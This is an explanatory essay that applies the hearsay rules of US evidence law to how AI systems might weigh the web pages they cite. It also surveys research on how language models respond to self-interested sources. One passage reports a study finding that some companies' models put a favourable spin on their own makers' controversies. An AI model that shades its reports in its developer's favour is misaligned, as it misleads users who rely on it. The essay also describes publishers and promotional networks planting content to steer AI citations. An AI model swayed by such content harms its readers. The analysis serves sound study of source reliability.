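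A published reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, accepts much of this but rejects the division of evidence into what comes from persons and what comes from processes, because most evidence mixes the two. A chemist's certificate that a powder is cocaine combines a machine's reading with the chemist's assurance that the machine was clean and working. An eyewitness's choice from a set of photographs depends partly on how the police arranged them. The reply proposes asking, for every kind of evidence, whether jurors have the background to judge it. It argues that they already do for records of routine trade, so neither the clerk's testimony nor further information about the process is necessary.

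The disagreement about business records is therefore fairly narrow. Both sides would admit the receipt without the cashier's testimony, but Cheng wants a chance to test the till. The reply seems right about an ordinary receipt, since most jurors have seen hundreds and know roughly how they go wrong. It is less convincing for a complex accounting system. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on shortfalls recorded by its Horizon software. It later emerged that faults in the software could create false shortfalls. The records were routine and the Post Office relied on them, yet many branch operators who said the figures were wrong could not get the information to prove it.

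Readers of AI answers are in a similar position, because they can't inspect the process behind a cited page. The reply recommends black-box testing, which means comparing a system's outputs with known facts and counting the errors, without examining how the system works. A developer could check a few hundred council pages on bin collections against what happened, and do the same for sports results on news sites. The error rates would show which routines deserve trust, and for which kinds of fact.

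### A test for cited pages

The two limiting cases and the four explanations suggest that an AI system should ask whether a page was made to persuade or for use by people who would suffer from its errors. Those people should be the publisher, or others who can make the publisher correct the page. A business record is more reliable because its errors cause trouble for whoever keeps it, whereas readers of a bad medical blog may suffer badly from its errors without the blogger ever hearing about it.

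| Page | Main purpose | What an error does to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Museum's admission prices | Telling visitors and desk staff what to charge or pay | Causes arguments at the desk |
| Railway timetable | Running trains and catching them | Brings complaints and missed connections |
| Manufacturer's comparison with a rival | Winning customers | May increase sales if it favours the manufacturer |
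| Sponsored travel post | Attracting visitors for the sponsor | Little, if it flatters the sponsor |

The same publisher can produce both routine records and promotional claims. A museum's price list is a good source on Sunday admission, but its claim to be the region's best day out deserves hardly any weight. An AI system would have to apply the test to individual statements, because a list of trusted websites would treat both the same. Even a single product page can mix the two, listing dimensions that the factory and customers rely on beside a promise of "unmatched comfort".

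The conditions of Rule 803(6) suggest some other checks. A page is stronger evidence if it is dated close to the event, its writer was in a position to know, and its publisher regularly produces pages of that kind. The date also limits what the page can prove, as with the PayPal article that named a former chief executive.

An AI system that takes the business records exception as a model would have to look for signs of untrustworthiness itself, because no opponent challenges the pages it cites. If it accepted every page that looked routine, it would ignore the part of the rule that excludes untrustworthy records.

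### Pages written so that AI systems will cite them

Many publishers now edit their pages, mostly for commercial reasons, to make AI systems more likely to cite them. This practice is known as generative engine optimisation. In the BBC's *Publishers fear AI summaries are hitting online traffic*, an interviewee from the publishing business wants to make sure "that it's us being cited and not our rivals", and recommends good writing as one way to do this.

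An optimised page is not automatically a bad source, because good writing also helps readers. But publishers can also add features that only make a page look reliable. In the 2024 paper that introduced the term, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how prominently AI answers used them. Adding statistics, quotations and references to other sources raised prominence by up to about 40%, while repeating keywords, an old search-engine trick, had little effect.

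In later experiments with their 2025 benchmark, C-SEO Bench, Haritz Puerto and colleagues found that most of the rewriting methods had little effect and often made a page do worse. Moving a page higher in the list of passages given to the model, the aim of traditional search optimisation, worked much better. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more competitors adopted the same methods. In tests in *SAGEO Arena*, the simulated search pipeline, existing rewriting methods also often hurt pages at the search and ranking stages, before the model could cite them.

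The early success probably came partly from testing pages that were already certain to reach the model. Commercial systems change quickly, so the current effect of any one trick is uncertain. But the experiments suggest ranking matters more than style. This is only mildly reassuring, because publishers can also pay specialists to improve their ranking.

Optimisation changes what a reader can infer from a signal. If only careful authors included statistics and references, their presence would be evidence of care. Once careless authors add them just as often, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and they are no longer evidence of care. An AI system can recover some of the lost information by checking whether the references exist and support the text, since getting an independent source to agree with the text is harder than adding a reference. It should also give a page no credit for being frequently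 cited by AI systems, because the publisher may have paid for those citations.

*Palmer v. Hoffman* is a useful but limited comparison. The engineer made his statement for a particular dispute, while an optimised page may have existed for years before anyone edited it for AI systems. A railway that rewrites its timetable so that software can read it more easily is still publishing a timetable. The case is closer to a page created only to win citations, such as a company's list of the ten best products in its field with its own product at the top.

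### Official pages and local newspapers

An AI system that prefers official sources might seem to apply the public records exception well. In *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, a report for the trade publication Press Gazette, Waugh (2026) describes a study of how five AI search products answer local questions in Britain. The researchers asked the products 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, housing and council decisions. The answers to the 30,000 prompts contained 244,725 citations to about 10,000 websites.

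ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime. Among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most for local questions, the only local title was Wales Online, in 18th place. Waugh reports that ChatGPT used local news sources for 0.9% of questions, but also that it cited local newspapers at a rate of 21.2%, slightly ahead of national ones at 18.8%. The 0.9% and 21.2% figures presumably measure different things, so neither is a safe estimate of how often a local newspaper appears in an answer.

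Searchable, the firm that did the study, specialises in visibility in AI search. It benefits if publishers worry about being left out of AI answers, so the study partly resembles a document made to persuade. The study is still worth considering because the firm has no obvious interest in whether councils or newspapers are more prominent, and others could repeat the prompts. The finding that official websites are prominent is also unsurprising, because many of the questions were about what councils and police forces had done.

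Official records are most reliable about an institution's own actions. A council's minutes are strong evidence that it approved a housing development on a certain date, because officials have to act on the decision and councillors can correct the minutes. They are much weaker evidence that the development will ease a housing shortage, and they may leave out why a councillor changed sides, what residents shouted from the gallery, or a problem that nobody reported to the council. Many official web pages are a different kind of document. A council's news page is often closer to advertising, and a police force's appeal for witnesses may repeat a victim's account that no officer could confirm, which is the same problem as in *Johnson v. Lutz*.

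Omissions from an official website need the same care. If a council keeps a complete register of planning applications, a missing entry is good evidence that nobody applied. But if the council's news page mentions no scandal, that is very weak evidence that none occurred, because the council doesn't routinely report its own scandals.

A local newspaper usually fails the strict test for a business record, because its reporters depend on informants who have no duty to be accurate. But a reporter can ask questions the council would rather not answer and print objections the minutes omit. An AI system describing a disputed planning decision would do better to cite the minutes for the vote and the newspaper for the dispute, provided the newspaper is real and not an undisclosed partisan site. An answer that cites only the council may be accurate but leave the reader unaware that anyone objected.

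## Statements against the speaker's own interest

The hearsay exception for statements against interest admits some out-of-court statements because making them could have harmed the speaker. For the same reason, most people will believe a museum that announces its roof leaked and ruined two paintings. Its claim to be the region's best day out is weaker evidence, because it would say that whether or not it was true.

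### The conditions of Rule 804(b)(3)

Suppose Tom is on trial for breaking into a shop, and another man, Carl, once told a friend, "I broke into that shop." Tom's lawyer wants the friend to repeat the remark to the jury.

A court admits Carl's remark only if he is unavailable as a witness. Under Rule 804(a), a declarant is unavailable if he has died, is too ill to attend, can't remember the subject, refuses to testify despite a court order, claims a privilege such as the right against self-incrimination, or stays away despite reasonable efforts to bring him to court. A hotel's records, by contrast, are admissible even when the clerk could testify.

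*Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the current Federal Rules of Evidence, also requires the remark to be so damaging that no sensible person in Carl's place would have made it without believing it. When made, the statement must have seriously threatened the speaker's money or property, undermined a legal claim of theirs, or exposed them to civil or criminal liability. Embarrassment alone does not count in federal court, but one state's version, reproduced in Open Casebook's *803(24): Statements Against Interest*, adds "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace" and applies even if the speaker could testify.

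In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs "corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness". Until 2010, the rule's wording required this only for statements that helped the accused, but according to an evidence text on vLex, federal courts had already applied the requirement to statements offered by the prosecution.

An amendment to this last condition took effect on December 1, 2024, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*. Some courts had refused to look at independent evidence and considered only the circumstances of the remark, such as its timing and the speaker's likely motives. Judges must now consider any evidence that supports or undermines the remark. A camera recording of Carl near the shop would help Tom's case, and a hotel record placing Carl in another city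 would hurt it. The committee note mentions *Donnelly v. United States* (1913), in which the Supreme Court excluded another man's confession despite independent evidence that it was accurate. Such exclusions can be serious errors. A report from New Jersey Courts describes a felony murder case in which an exclusion of this kind denied the defendant a meaningful chance to argue that a co-defendant was responsible.

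### *Williamson v. United States*

People who confess usually also say things that don't incriminate them. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided which parts of a confession the exception covers.

A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases in his rental car. Harris told Donald Walton, a federal drug agent, that he had got the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that he was to leave it in a dumpster that night. When Walton began to arrange a delivery under police watch, Harris said the story wasn't true. He said he had been taking the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who was driving ahead in another car and had turned back in time to see the search. Harris said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson. He would not let Walton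 record him or sign a written version.

Other evidence pointed to Williamson. The luggage bore his sister's initials, and the rental agreement listed him as an additional driver. But Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even with immunity and under a court order, so the judge let Walton repeat everything Harris had told him. The jury convicted Williamson.

The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion held that the exception covers only the remarks in a confession that damage the speaker. She wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", and Harris's invented dumpster story was an example. His admission that he knew about the cocaine would qualify, because it gave up his only possible defence. His remarks about Williamson did little to incriminate him and may have helped him, since minor participants in a conspiracy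 often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the leaders. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which remarks qualified.

A statement can be against the speaker's interest without sounding like a confession. Justice Antonin Scalia imagined a man who says he lawfully bought a gun, parked his blue Edsel outside a bank with the keys in the ignition, and then robbed the bank. Buying the gun and parking the car are innocent on their own, but in context they help to convict him. Justice O'Connor thought that "Sam and I went to Joe's house" could also be against the speaker's interest if being linked to Sam and Joe would implicate the speaker in their conspiracy.

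Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three others would have excluded all of Harris's statements. Police had caught him with enough cocaine for a minimum sentence of 12 years, and he had little chance of successfully denying that he knew about it, so he had little left to lose by admitting it. Her argument exposes a weakness in the simple version of the heuristic, because how much an admission hurts the speaker depends on what would have happened without it.

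Justice Anthony Kennedy and two other justices would have admitted more than the majority, including related remarks that were neutral. They would still have excluded remarks that shifted blame, and the entire statement if the government had offered leniency in exchange for it. Kennedy objected that under the majority's approach, if an absent man had said "I robbed the store alone", a defendant on trial for the robbery could use only "I robbed the store", without the word "alone", which clears the defendant.

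Courts have become warier of confessions that blame others. Smith (2003) explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that after *Lilly v. Virginia* (1999), a statement's harm to its speaker was no longer enough to satisfy the constitutional right to confront witnesses. *Crawford* changed the test in 2004, and prosecutors now generally can't use an accomplice's statement to the police unless the defence has had a chance to cross-examine the accomplice.

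### Statements by an opposing party

Lawyers also use the word "admission" for a party's own statement that the opposing side offers against him. Suppose Tom texts a friend on Friday afternoon, "I'm in town until Sunday." Later the police suspect him of a burglary in town that weekend, and he says he was abroad the whole time. The prosecutor can use the text against him under Rule 801(d)(2), even though it was harmless when he sent it and even if he testifies.

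The rule, as reprinted by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, covers a party's own statements, statements the party adopted, and statements by the party's authorised speakers, by its employees on matters within their jobs, and by its co-conspirators in furtherance of the conspiracy. The Advisory Committee justified the rule by the adversarial nature of litigation and required no guarantee that the statements were trustworthy. A party has little ground to complain about having had no chance to cross-examine themselves.

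A company has little ground to object when an AI system quotes its old blog posts against it. Quoting them is fair to the company, but that is no reason to think the posts are accurate. Readers have extra reason to believe a post only if publishing it was against the company's interests at the time.

### Admissions and boasts as likelihood ratios

A reader can use the likelihood ratio to estimate how much more to believe a claim when the speaker makes it against their own interest. For example, a phone maker might say that its latest model's battery can catch fire, or that it lasts two days. Before the company says anything, the reader gives each claim odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. All figures are illustrative.

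A company would rarely admit to a fire risk that exists, perhaps with probability 0.10, and would almost never announce one that doesn't, perhaps with probability 0.002.

admission: 0.10 ÷ 0.002 = 50  
posterior odds = 1/4 × 50 = 12.5, a probability of about 93%

It would boast about a two-day battery with probability 0.9 if the claim was true and 0.6 if it was false.

boast: 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5  
posterior odds = 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%

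A company's admission that its battery is dangerous is strong evidence because a company with a safe battery would be much less likely to make it. This is true even though a company with a dangerous battery would usually stay silent.

The pattern reverses when the company says nothing. If it never mentions fires, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.998, and the reader's probability of a fire risk falls only from 20% to about 18%. If it never claims a two-day battery, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, and the reader's probability that the battery lasts two days falls to about 6%. A missing boast can therefore be more informative than the boast would have been, provided the reader has looked where the company would have made it.

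Some interested sources are more informative than this boast. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning medical trials, cites a review of 75 methodological studies in which industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research. This suggests that an AI system should discount company-funded trials rather than ignore them. The figure is not a likelihood ratio, however, because it doesn't show how many of the conclusions were true, and the difference may be partly due to companies choosing more promising treatments to test.

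### Where the heuristic fails

A reviewer who complains about a blender's ugly box before praising its motor has made a real but minor admission. The box probably is ugly, but it would be a mistake to give the praise more weight because of the complaint, as O'Connor warned in *Williamson*. If the reviewer earns a commission, a minor criticism may even increase sales by making the rest of the review look honest.

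False confessions are harder to explain, because the speaker seems to have so much to lose. In 1989 the New York police questioned several teenagers about the rape of a jogger in Central Park. Four of them confessed on video to taking part, though their accounts conflicted on who had done what. Juries convicted all four, along with a fifth boy. In 2002 Matias Reyes, who was already serving a life sentence for other crimes, said he had committed the rape alone. His DNA matched, and a court vacated the five convictions.

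The boys later said they had expected to go home if they confessed, so confessing may have seemed to be in their interest at the time. Reyes risked little, because it was too late to prosecute him for the rape. How much each confession seemed to harm the speaker was therefore a poor guide to whether it was true, and the DNA settled the question. Pressure raises the probability of a false admission. In the earlier calculation, if that probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02, the ratio falls from 50 to 5 and the posterior probability from 93% to about 56%.

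The exception guards mainly against insincerity, and much less against faulty perception or memory. A driver who says "I must have hit him" may sincerely believe it and be wrong, because another car caused the injury.

Some speakers misjudge their interests, or don't expect outsiders to read what they write. *INDRA* (2026) describes an AI tool for searching the internal archives of tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical companies, which mostly became public through litigation. An employee who wrote to a colleague about a product's dangers may not have expected the memo to cause any harm, and so may not have been risking anything by being candid. The memo may still be good evidence, because a private note to a colleague who needs the facts is unlikely to be public relations. This is closer to the reason for trusting business records, and an AI system should not count the eventual scandal as a second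 reason to believe the memo.

Warnings can also advertise a product. When an AI company warns that its new model could break into most computer networks, the warning may persuade customers and investors that the model is powerful, and it may protect the company if someone later sues over harm. The company could well be right, but it might say much the same about a less capable model, so the warning alone is only weak evidence. An admission that its safeguards failed a test, with the failure rate, is stronger evidence because it is more damaging to the company. So is a decision to give up revenue by delaying the release, if outsiders can confirm that the model was otherwise ready to sell.

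### Weighing a page sentence by sentence

*Williamson* suggests that an AI system should judge a company's statements one at a time. A hypothetical recall notice for an electric heater shows how much statements in the same notice can differ.

| Sentence in the notice | Effect on the maker | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Eleven heaters have caught fire." | Invites claims for damages | Strong evidence of at least eleven fires |
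| "Nobody was hurt." | Limits those claims | Look for another source |
| "The fault lay in a supplier's switch." | Shifts the blame | Report as the maker's account |
| "Our new model is the safest on the market." | Wins customers | Give hardly any weight |

Even the first sentence is only partly against the maker's interest. The maker would benefit from undercounting the fires, so the notice is good evidence that there were at least eleven but does not reliably rule out more.

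Kennedy's objection still matters when the system writes its answer. If a sentence makes sense only in context, the system should include the surrounding sentences, even if they are less credible. A court in *Williamson*'s position had to admit or exclude each remark, but an AI system can report that the maker admits eleven fires and blames a supplier, and make clear that the blame is the maker's own claim.

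Language models tend to rank sources differently. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that they favor government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. They may therefore rank a ministry's claim about its own success above an engineer's admission of a mistake.

The AI system's developer may have an interest too. In *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), researchers asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored the answers for favourable spin. Some companies' models downplayed their own makers' controversies, but the researchers found no evidence that Alibaba's, Meta's or Google's models did so. A reader who asks about an AI company's failings would be wise to ask another company's model as well.

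### Whether language models discount self-interested sources

Models can discount a statement when the speaker's self-interest is obvious. In the first experiment of *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one player in a game either received advice from another or secretly saw the other's answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, changed their own answers more after secretly seeing the other player's answer than after receiving advice. A similar argument supports trusting a private memo over a press release.

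Next came recommendations about finance, property and medicine from a stranger, a neighbour, a friend or a lover, each of whom stood to gain a stated amount. Wu and colleagues compared the models' reactions with a formula for what the speaker wants:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The speaker's altruism, λ, runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A rational listener infers from the recommendation how good the product probably is. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the rational listener's estimates at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models built to reason at length did worse, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33.

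The skill mostly disappeared with real advertising. The researchers removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos and asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. If the models took account of motives, their ratings of trustworthiness and gain should have helped to predict their product ratings. The correlation with the rational standard stayed below 0.2 under every prompt except those that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, which raised it to 0.31 at best. The test measures whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, so it doesn't show whether the models overrated the products. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

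Labels seem to help AI agents take a seller's motive into account. Shopping agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) chose a product less often when it had a "Sponsored" tag, though an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to choose it. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI consumers generally avoided experts whose prices rewarded dishonesty, but ignored the bad incentives when prices were low enough.

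More recent models can often recognise bad advice but still follow it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as choosing the best second-hand listing without falling for a scam. The adviser's aim was hidden, so the models had to infer it from the advice. Advice from a malicious adviser cut their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54.

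A warning that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points. A more elaborate method, in which the model scored the advised action without seeing the adviser's persuasive wording, recovered 36. Both methods also lost about 16 or 17 points when the adviser was honest.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, encountered the same difficulty with fabricated statistics. When they told models exactly which statistical checks to make, the models that became more sceptical of impossible figures also became more sceptical of valid ones. They call this blanket scepticism, but the term fits Claude Opus 4.5 less well, because its reliance on the impossible figures fell about twice as much as its reliance on the valid ones. A general instruction to distrust interested sources could similarly make a model doubt a company's admissions as well as its boasts. Asking who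 gains from each sentence seems more promising, though none of these experiments tested it.

Models are also poor at using a source's general reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, told them that a named news site gave a different answer, and measured how far the models shifted their answers. The models shifted barely more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and a site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models were no better.

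This all assumes the interest is visible, and sellers have good reason to hide it. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms that published about 466,000 apparently promotional articles. The accounts posed as experts or news outlets, and many of the articles ranked a client first. When the researchers asked Baidu's Wenxin assistant to rank road bikes, two of its three answers described "one king and four queens" among the makers. The "king" was a client that the network had named in 1,185 articles.

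Across nine AI assistants, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, while the higher one includes any page that names the client, including some genuine coverage. A single article of this kind looks like an independent opinion, so an AI system that reads only the text cannot detect the interest behind it and discount the article accordingly. The pattern is visible only across accounts, for example when several praise the same obscure brand on the same day.

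## Excited utterances and statements made at the moment

The exception for statements against interest depends on the speaker having a reason not to lie. The exceptions for statements made at the moment and for excited utterances depend on the speaker having little opportunity to lie, because the event is still going on or has left the speaker too shaken to make anything up. Live posts and early news reports seem to have the same advantages, so the reasoning matters for AI systems that cite them.

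### Immediacy and shock

Susan tells a friend on the phone on Friday, "Tom's just walked past the bakery." Her remark is a present sense impression under Rule 803(1), which covers a statement "describing or explaining an event or condition" that the declarant makes while perceiving it or immediately afterwards. The friend may repeat the remark in court to prove that Tom was in town.

A few minutes later, a car mounts the pavement and misses Susan by inches. She screams, "That was Tom!" This is an excited utterance under Rule 803(2), which covers a statement "relating to a startling event or condition" that the declarant makes while still under the stress of the excitement. Both exceptions apply even if Susan could testify.

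The case for admitting the remark about the bakery rests on immediacy:

1. Susan describes Tom as she sees him.
2. Inventing a lie takes longer than that.
3. So does forgetting.
4. Her remark is therefore probably sincere, and a faulty memory has not distorted it.

The case for admitting the scream rests on shock:

1. The car has badly frightened Susan.
2. People that frightened cannot reflect until they calm down.
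3. Lying requires reflection.
4. Whatever she says before she calms down is therefore probably sincere.

The evidence text *§ 33.19 Key Points* describes the arguments for admitting statements made at the moment and excited utterances as a lack of time and a lack of capacity to fabricate. Neither argument removes all the hearsay dangers.

| Danger | Effect of immediacy | Effect of shock |
|---|---|---|
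| Insincerity | Less time to invent a lie | Supposedly less ability to invent one |
| Faulty memory | Almost no time to forget | Helps only if she speaks soon |
| Faulty perception | Little or none | May make it worse |
| Unclear wording | None | May make it worse |

If Susan honestly mistook another driver for Tom, her scream is sincere and wrong.

Scholars once treated the two arguments as rivals. In *Letting Sleeping Dogmas Lie*, Afzali (2017) recounts that James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century evidence scholar, favoured immediacy. Wigmore trusted only shock, and called a test based on timing alone "arbitrary and unreasoned". The federal rules adopted both exceptions in 1975, but lawyers rely on the excited utterance exception far more often. In *Abolishing the Excited Utterance Exception to the Rule Against Hearsay*, the law professor Alan Williams (2015) found 571 reported cases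 about excited utterances in the year to April 2014, and 157 about present sense impressions.

Excited utterances are probably more common because the rule is looser. The statement must be made while the excitement lasts, which can be well after the event, and it only has to relate to the event rather than describe it. But the Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, held that the exception did not apply to a victim who waited ten to twenty minutes for the police and paramedics and so had "ample time to reflect".

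Declarants must also have seen or heard the event themselves. This requirement is explicit in Rule 803(1), which refers to what the declarant perceived. Courts also require first-hand knowledge under Rule 803(2), although the rule does not mention it.

### *United States v. Boyce*

The best-known modern argument about these exceptions arose from an emergency call that Judge Ann Williams (2014) described in *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, her opinion for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

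At about 7:45 p.m. on March 27, 2010, Sarah Portis ran upstairs to a neighbour's home and called 911. She said that her child's father had just hit her and was "going crazy for no reason". When the operator asked about weapons, she said there was a gun. The operator asked whether he had it, and she first said she thought so, then yes, then that she had seen it. The operator warned her that she could go to jail for lying, and she replied that she was positive.

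The police arrived within minutes. One officer thought Portis looked as if she had just been in an argument or a fight. Darnell Boyce soon came back to the building, saw the officers and ran. An officer chased him and saw him throw a handgun over a garage. Police found a silver .357 Magnum in that area and three .357 bullets in Boyce's pocket. Boyce had earlier felony convictions, so it was a federal crime for him to have the gun or the bullets.

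Boyce wrote to Portis from jail, asking her to take back what she had said about the gun. He also drafted a letter for her to send him, saying she had lied out of jealousy. Portis did not testify at the trial. The prosecution played the recording of her call, the jury convicted Boyce, and the judge sentenced him to 210 months in prison.

Boyce argued on appeal that the call fitted neither exception. Portis had mentioned a gun only after the operator asked about weapons, and the court accepted that answering questions may allow more calculation than speaking unprompted. She had also gone to another flat before calling. The court therefore left open whether the call was a present sense impression, but upheld its admission as an excited utterance. Boyce also claimed that Portis was talking about a gun he had had on an earlier occasion. The judges answered that a victim who knows her attacker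 has a gun nearby is likely to mention it when she describes the attack.

The opinion also points out that Portis spoke before she had time to consider how her words might affect the father of her children. This is a better reason to value the call than any supposed inability to lie. Boyce spent months before the trial trying to change her story, but she made the call before he had the chance.

### Posner's objections

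In *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, Judge Richard Posner agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion attacking both exceptions. He complained that courts had stretched "immediately" to cover gaps of 10, 16 and even 23 minutes. He added that people can lie even when they speak immediately, as he would if an acquaintance asked whether a new dog was beautiful and he said yes despite finding it hideous. He cited research suggesting that a lie takes less than a second to invent and that most lies are spontaneous.

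He objected to excited utterances because people who have lost the capacity to reflect may also have lost the capacity to observe accurately. In his view, both exceptions rest only on "judicial habit", and judges should instead assess the reliability of each statement. According to Dunn (2019) in *The Residual Exception's Renaissance*, he later repeated his call to abolish both exceptions.

Alan Williams takes an example of an instant lie from the film *Casablanca*. Seconds after watching Rick Blaine shoot a Nazi officer, Captain Renault tells his men to "round up the usual suspects". Williams thinks a court would admit this as an excited utterance, making it evidence that someone else fired the shot.

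Even if most lies are spontaneous, spontaneous statements may still be more honest than planned ones, because people say far more things spontaneously. This weakens one of Posner's arguments. For example, if people make 900 spontaneous statements and 100 planned ones, and 5% of the spontaneous statements and 20% of the planned ones are lies, they tell 45 spontaneous lies and 20 planned ones. About 69% of the lies are spontaneous, but a planned statement is four times as likely to be a lie.

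The other judges shared some of Posner's doubts. They quoted an earlier opinion in which he wrote that it is hard to take the argument from immediacy "entirely seriously". But they treated the exceptions as too well established to discard, and Boyce had not asked them to. Courts still use the traditional reasoning. In *United States v. Lundy* (2023), the Sixth Circuit relied on the idea that people are less likely to lie about an event before they have had time to reflect on it.

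### A defence in the *Albany Law Review*

Afzali replied that the rules should stay as they are. Afzali accepts that the psychological evidence is mixed and suggests that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle, so the article's main arguments are practical.

Afzali argues that judges can already exclude unreliable excited utterances. They can decide that an event was not startling enough or that the speaker was not upset enough, as a New York judge did with a caller who reported that somebody had been shot. They can also use Rule 403 when a statement would unfairly prejudice or mislead the jury. Afzali therefore sees no need for law professor Liesa Richter's proposal to let opponents challenge the trustworthiness of excited utterances, as they already can with business records.

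Afzali also opposes a rule that would admit these statements only when the declarant is unavailable. Portis could have testified, so the prosecution could not have used her call under that rule, and Boyce's attempts to influence her might have succeeded.

The point about intimidated witnesses is persuasive, but it shows that courts need such statements, not that they are accurate. The point about judges' discretion is less convincing. A judge who excludes a call because the caller was too calm still assumes that upset people are more reliable, the assumption Posner attacked.

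### How long a lie takes

After *Boyce*, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, gave the evidence rules committee a review of the science. *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions* (Lau, 2016) found no study that directly tested either exception. Researchers cannot ethically subject people to a violent attack to see whether they lie about it, so the evidence comes from simpler tasks.

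In a common design, a computer shows participants yes-or-no questions and uses the colour of the text to tell them whether to lie. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies of this general kind, with 3,307 participants. Lies took an average of 115 milliseconds longer than true answers in the studies that reported times. The standardised difference was 1.05 after a correction for unpublished results, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

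The effect is therefore consistent but far too small to support the way courts have used the exception. A 23-minute delay is 12,000 times as long as 115 milliseconds. Two earlier meta-analyses, based mostly on interviews, found almost no difference in response times. *Jumping the gun* (Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger, 2017) even found that people in a virtual-reality airport answered a security officer faster on the questions they lied about.

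These experiments probably understate how long it takes to come up with a useful lie. Participants in the computer tasks knew when to lie and only had to press a button, whereas Susan would have to see an advantage in lying about Tom and think of a plausible story. Lau concludes that the difficulty of doing this quickly may reduce lying without preventing it. The review also suggests that people tend to default to the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying and may tend to lie when they could gain from it, so Susan's motive may matter more than how quickly she spoke.

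If the argument from shock is right, people who can't think clearly should find it harder to lie. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) covers 21 studies in which participants lied or told the truth under extra strain, such as remembering a string of letters.

| Condition | True answers | Lies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra strain | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
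| Extra strain | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

The strain slowed true answers and left lies about as fast as before, which is the opposite of the prediction. But only one of the studies used stress and only one used time pressure, so this is weak evidence about terrified people.

Other experiments let participants decide whether to lie for a reward. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 of these, with 12,711 participants. Some participants were rushed, tired or distracted so that they would rely on intuition. These conditions raised the odds of lying by 46% when the lie harmed only something abstract, such as the research budget, but had no significant effect when it hurt another participant. Neither result suggests that people become more honest when they can't reflect.

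### What stress does to perception and memory

A frightened witness may be sincere and still give a poor account. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) combined 27 tests of witnesses' ability to identify a person and 36 of their ability to recall details. High stress modestly reduced accuracy in both, with an effect size of −0.31 for each. The effect on identification was larger in studies that staged a crime.

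In a 2009 study, Tim Valentine and Jan Mesout asked visitors to the London Dungeon, a horror attraction, to pick out an actor who had scared them in a dark maze. About 75% of the less anxious visitors succeeded, but only 17% of the more anxious ones did. The researchers could not control which visitors were anxious, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Later results are less consistent. *Effects of stress on eyewitness identification in the laboratory* reports no effect of stress on line-up accuracy among 129 people who were put under different amounts of stress and shown a video of a theft. In one experiment in *Non-linear effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, people under moderate stress did better than those under low or high stress. A 2023 commentary, *Correcting myths about stress and memory*, concludes that the research does not yet support any strong claim about stress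 during an event.

The effect may also depend on the detail in question. Lau describes evidence that a weapon draws a witness's attention, so the witness may take in the gun well but the face of the person holding it poorly. Portis already knew Boyce, and the dispute was about the gun, so her statement was much less risky to rely on than a frightened person's description of an unknown attacker.

Even if shock does reduce lying, a small increase in honest mistakes can cancel the benefit. Suppose that Susan, when calm, would name Tom as the driver with probability 0.6 if he was driving. If he was not, she would name him with probability 0.10, half of it from lying and half from mistakes. Shock then cuts the lying to 0.01 but raises the mistakes to 0.12. With these invented figures:

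calm: 0.6 ÷ 0.10 = 6  
shocked: 0.6 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 4.6

The scream is more sincere than a calm statement but is weaker evidence.

### Text messages and social media

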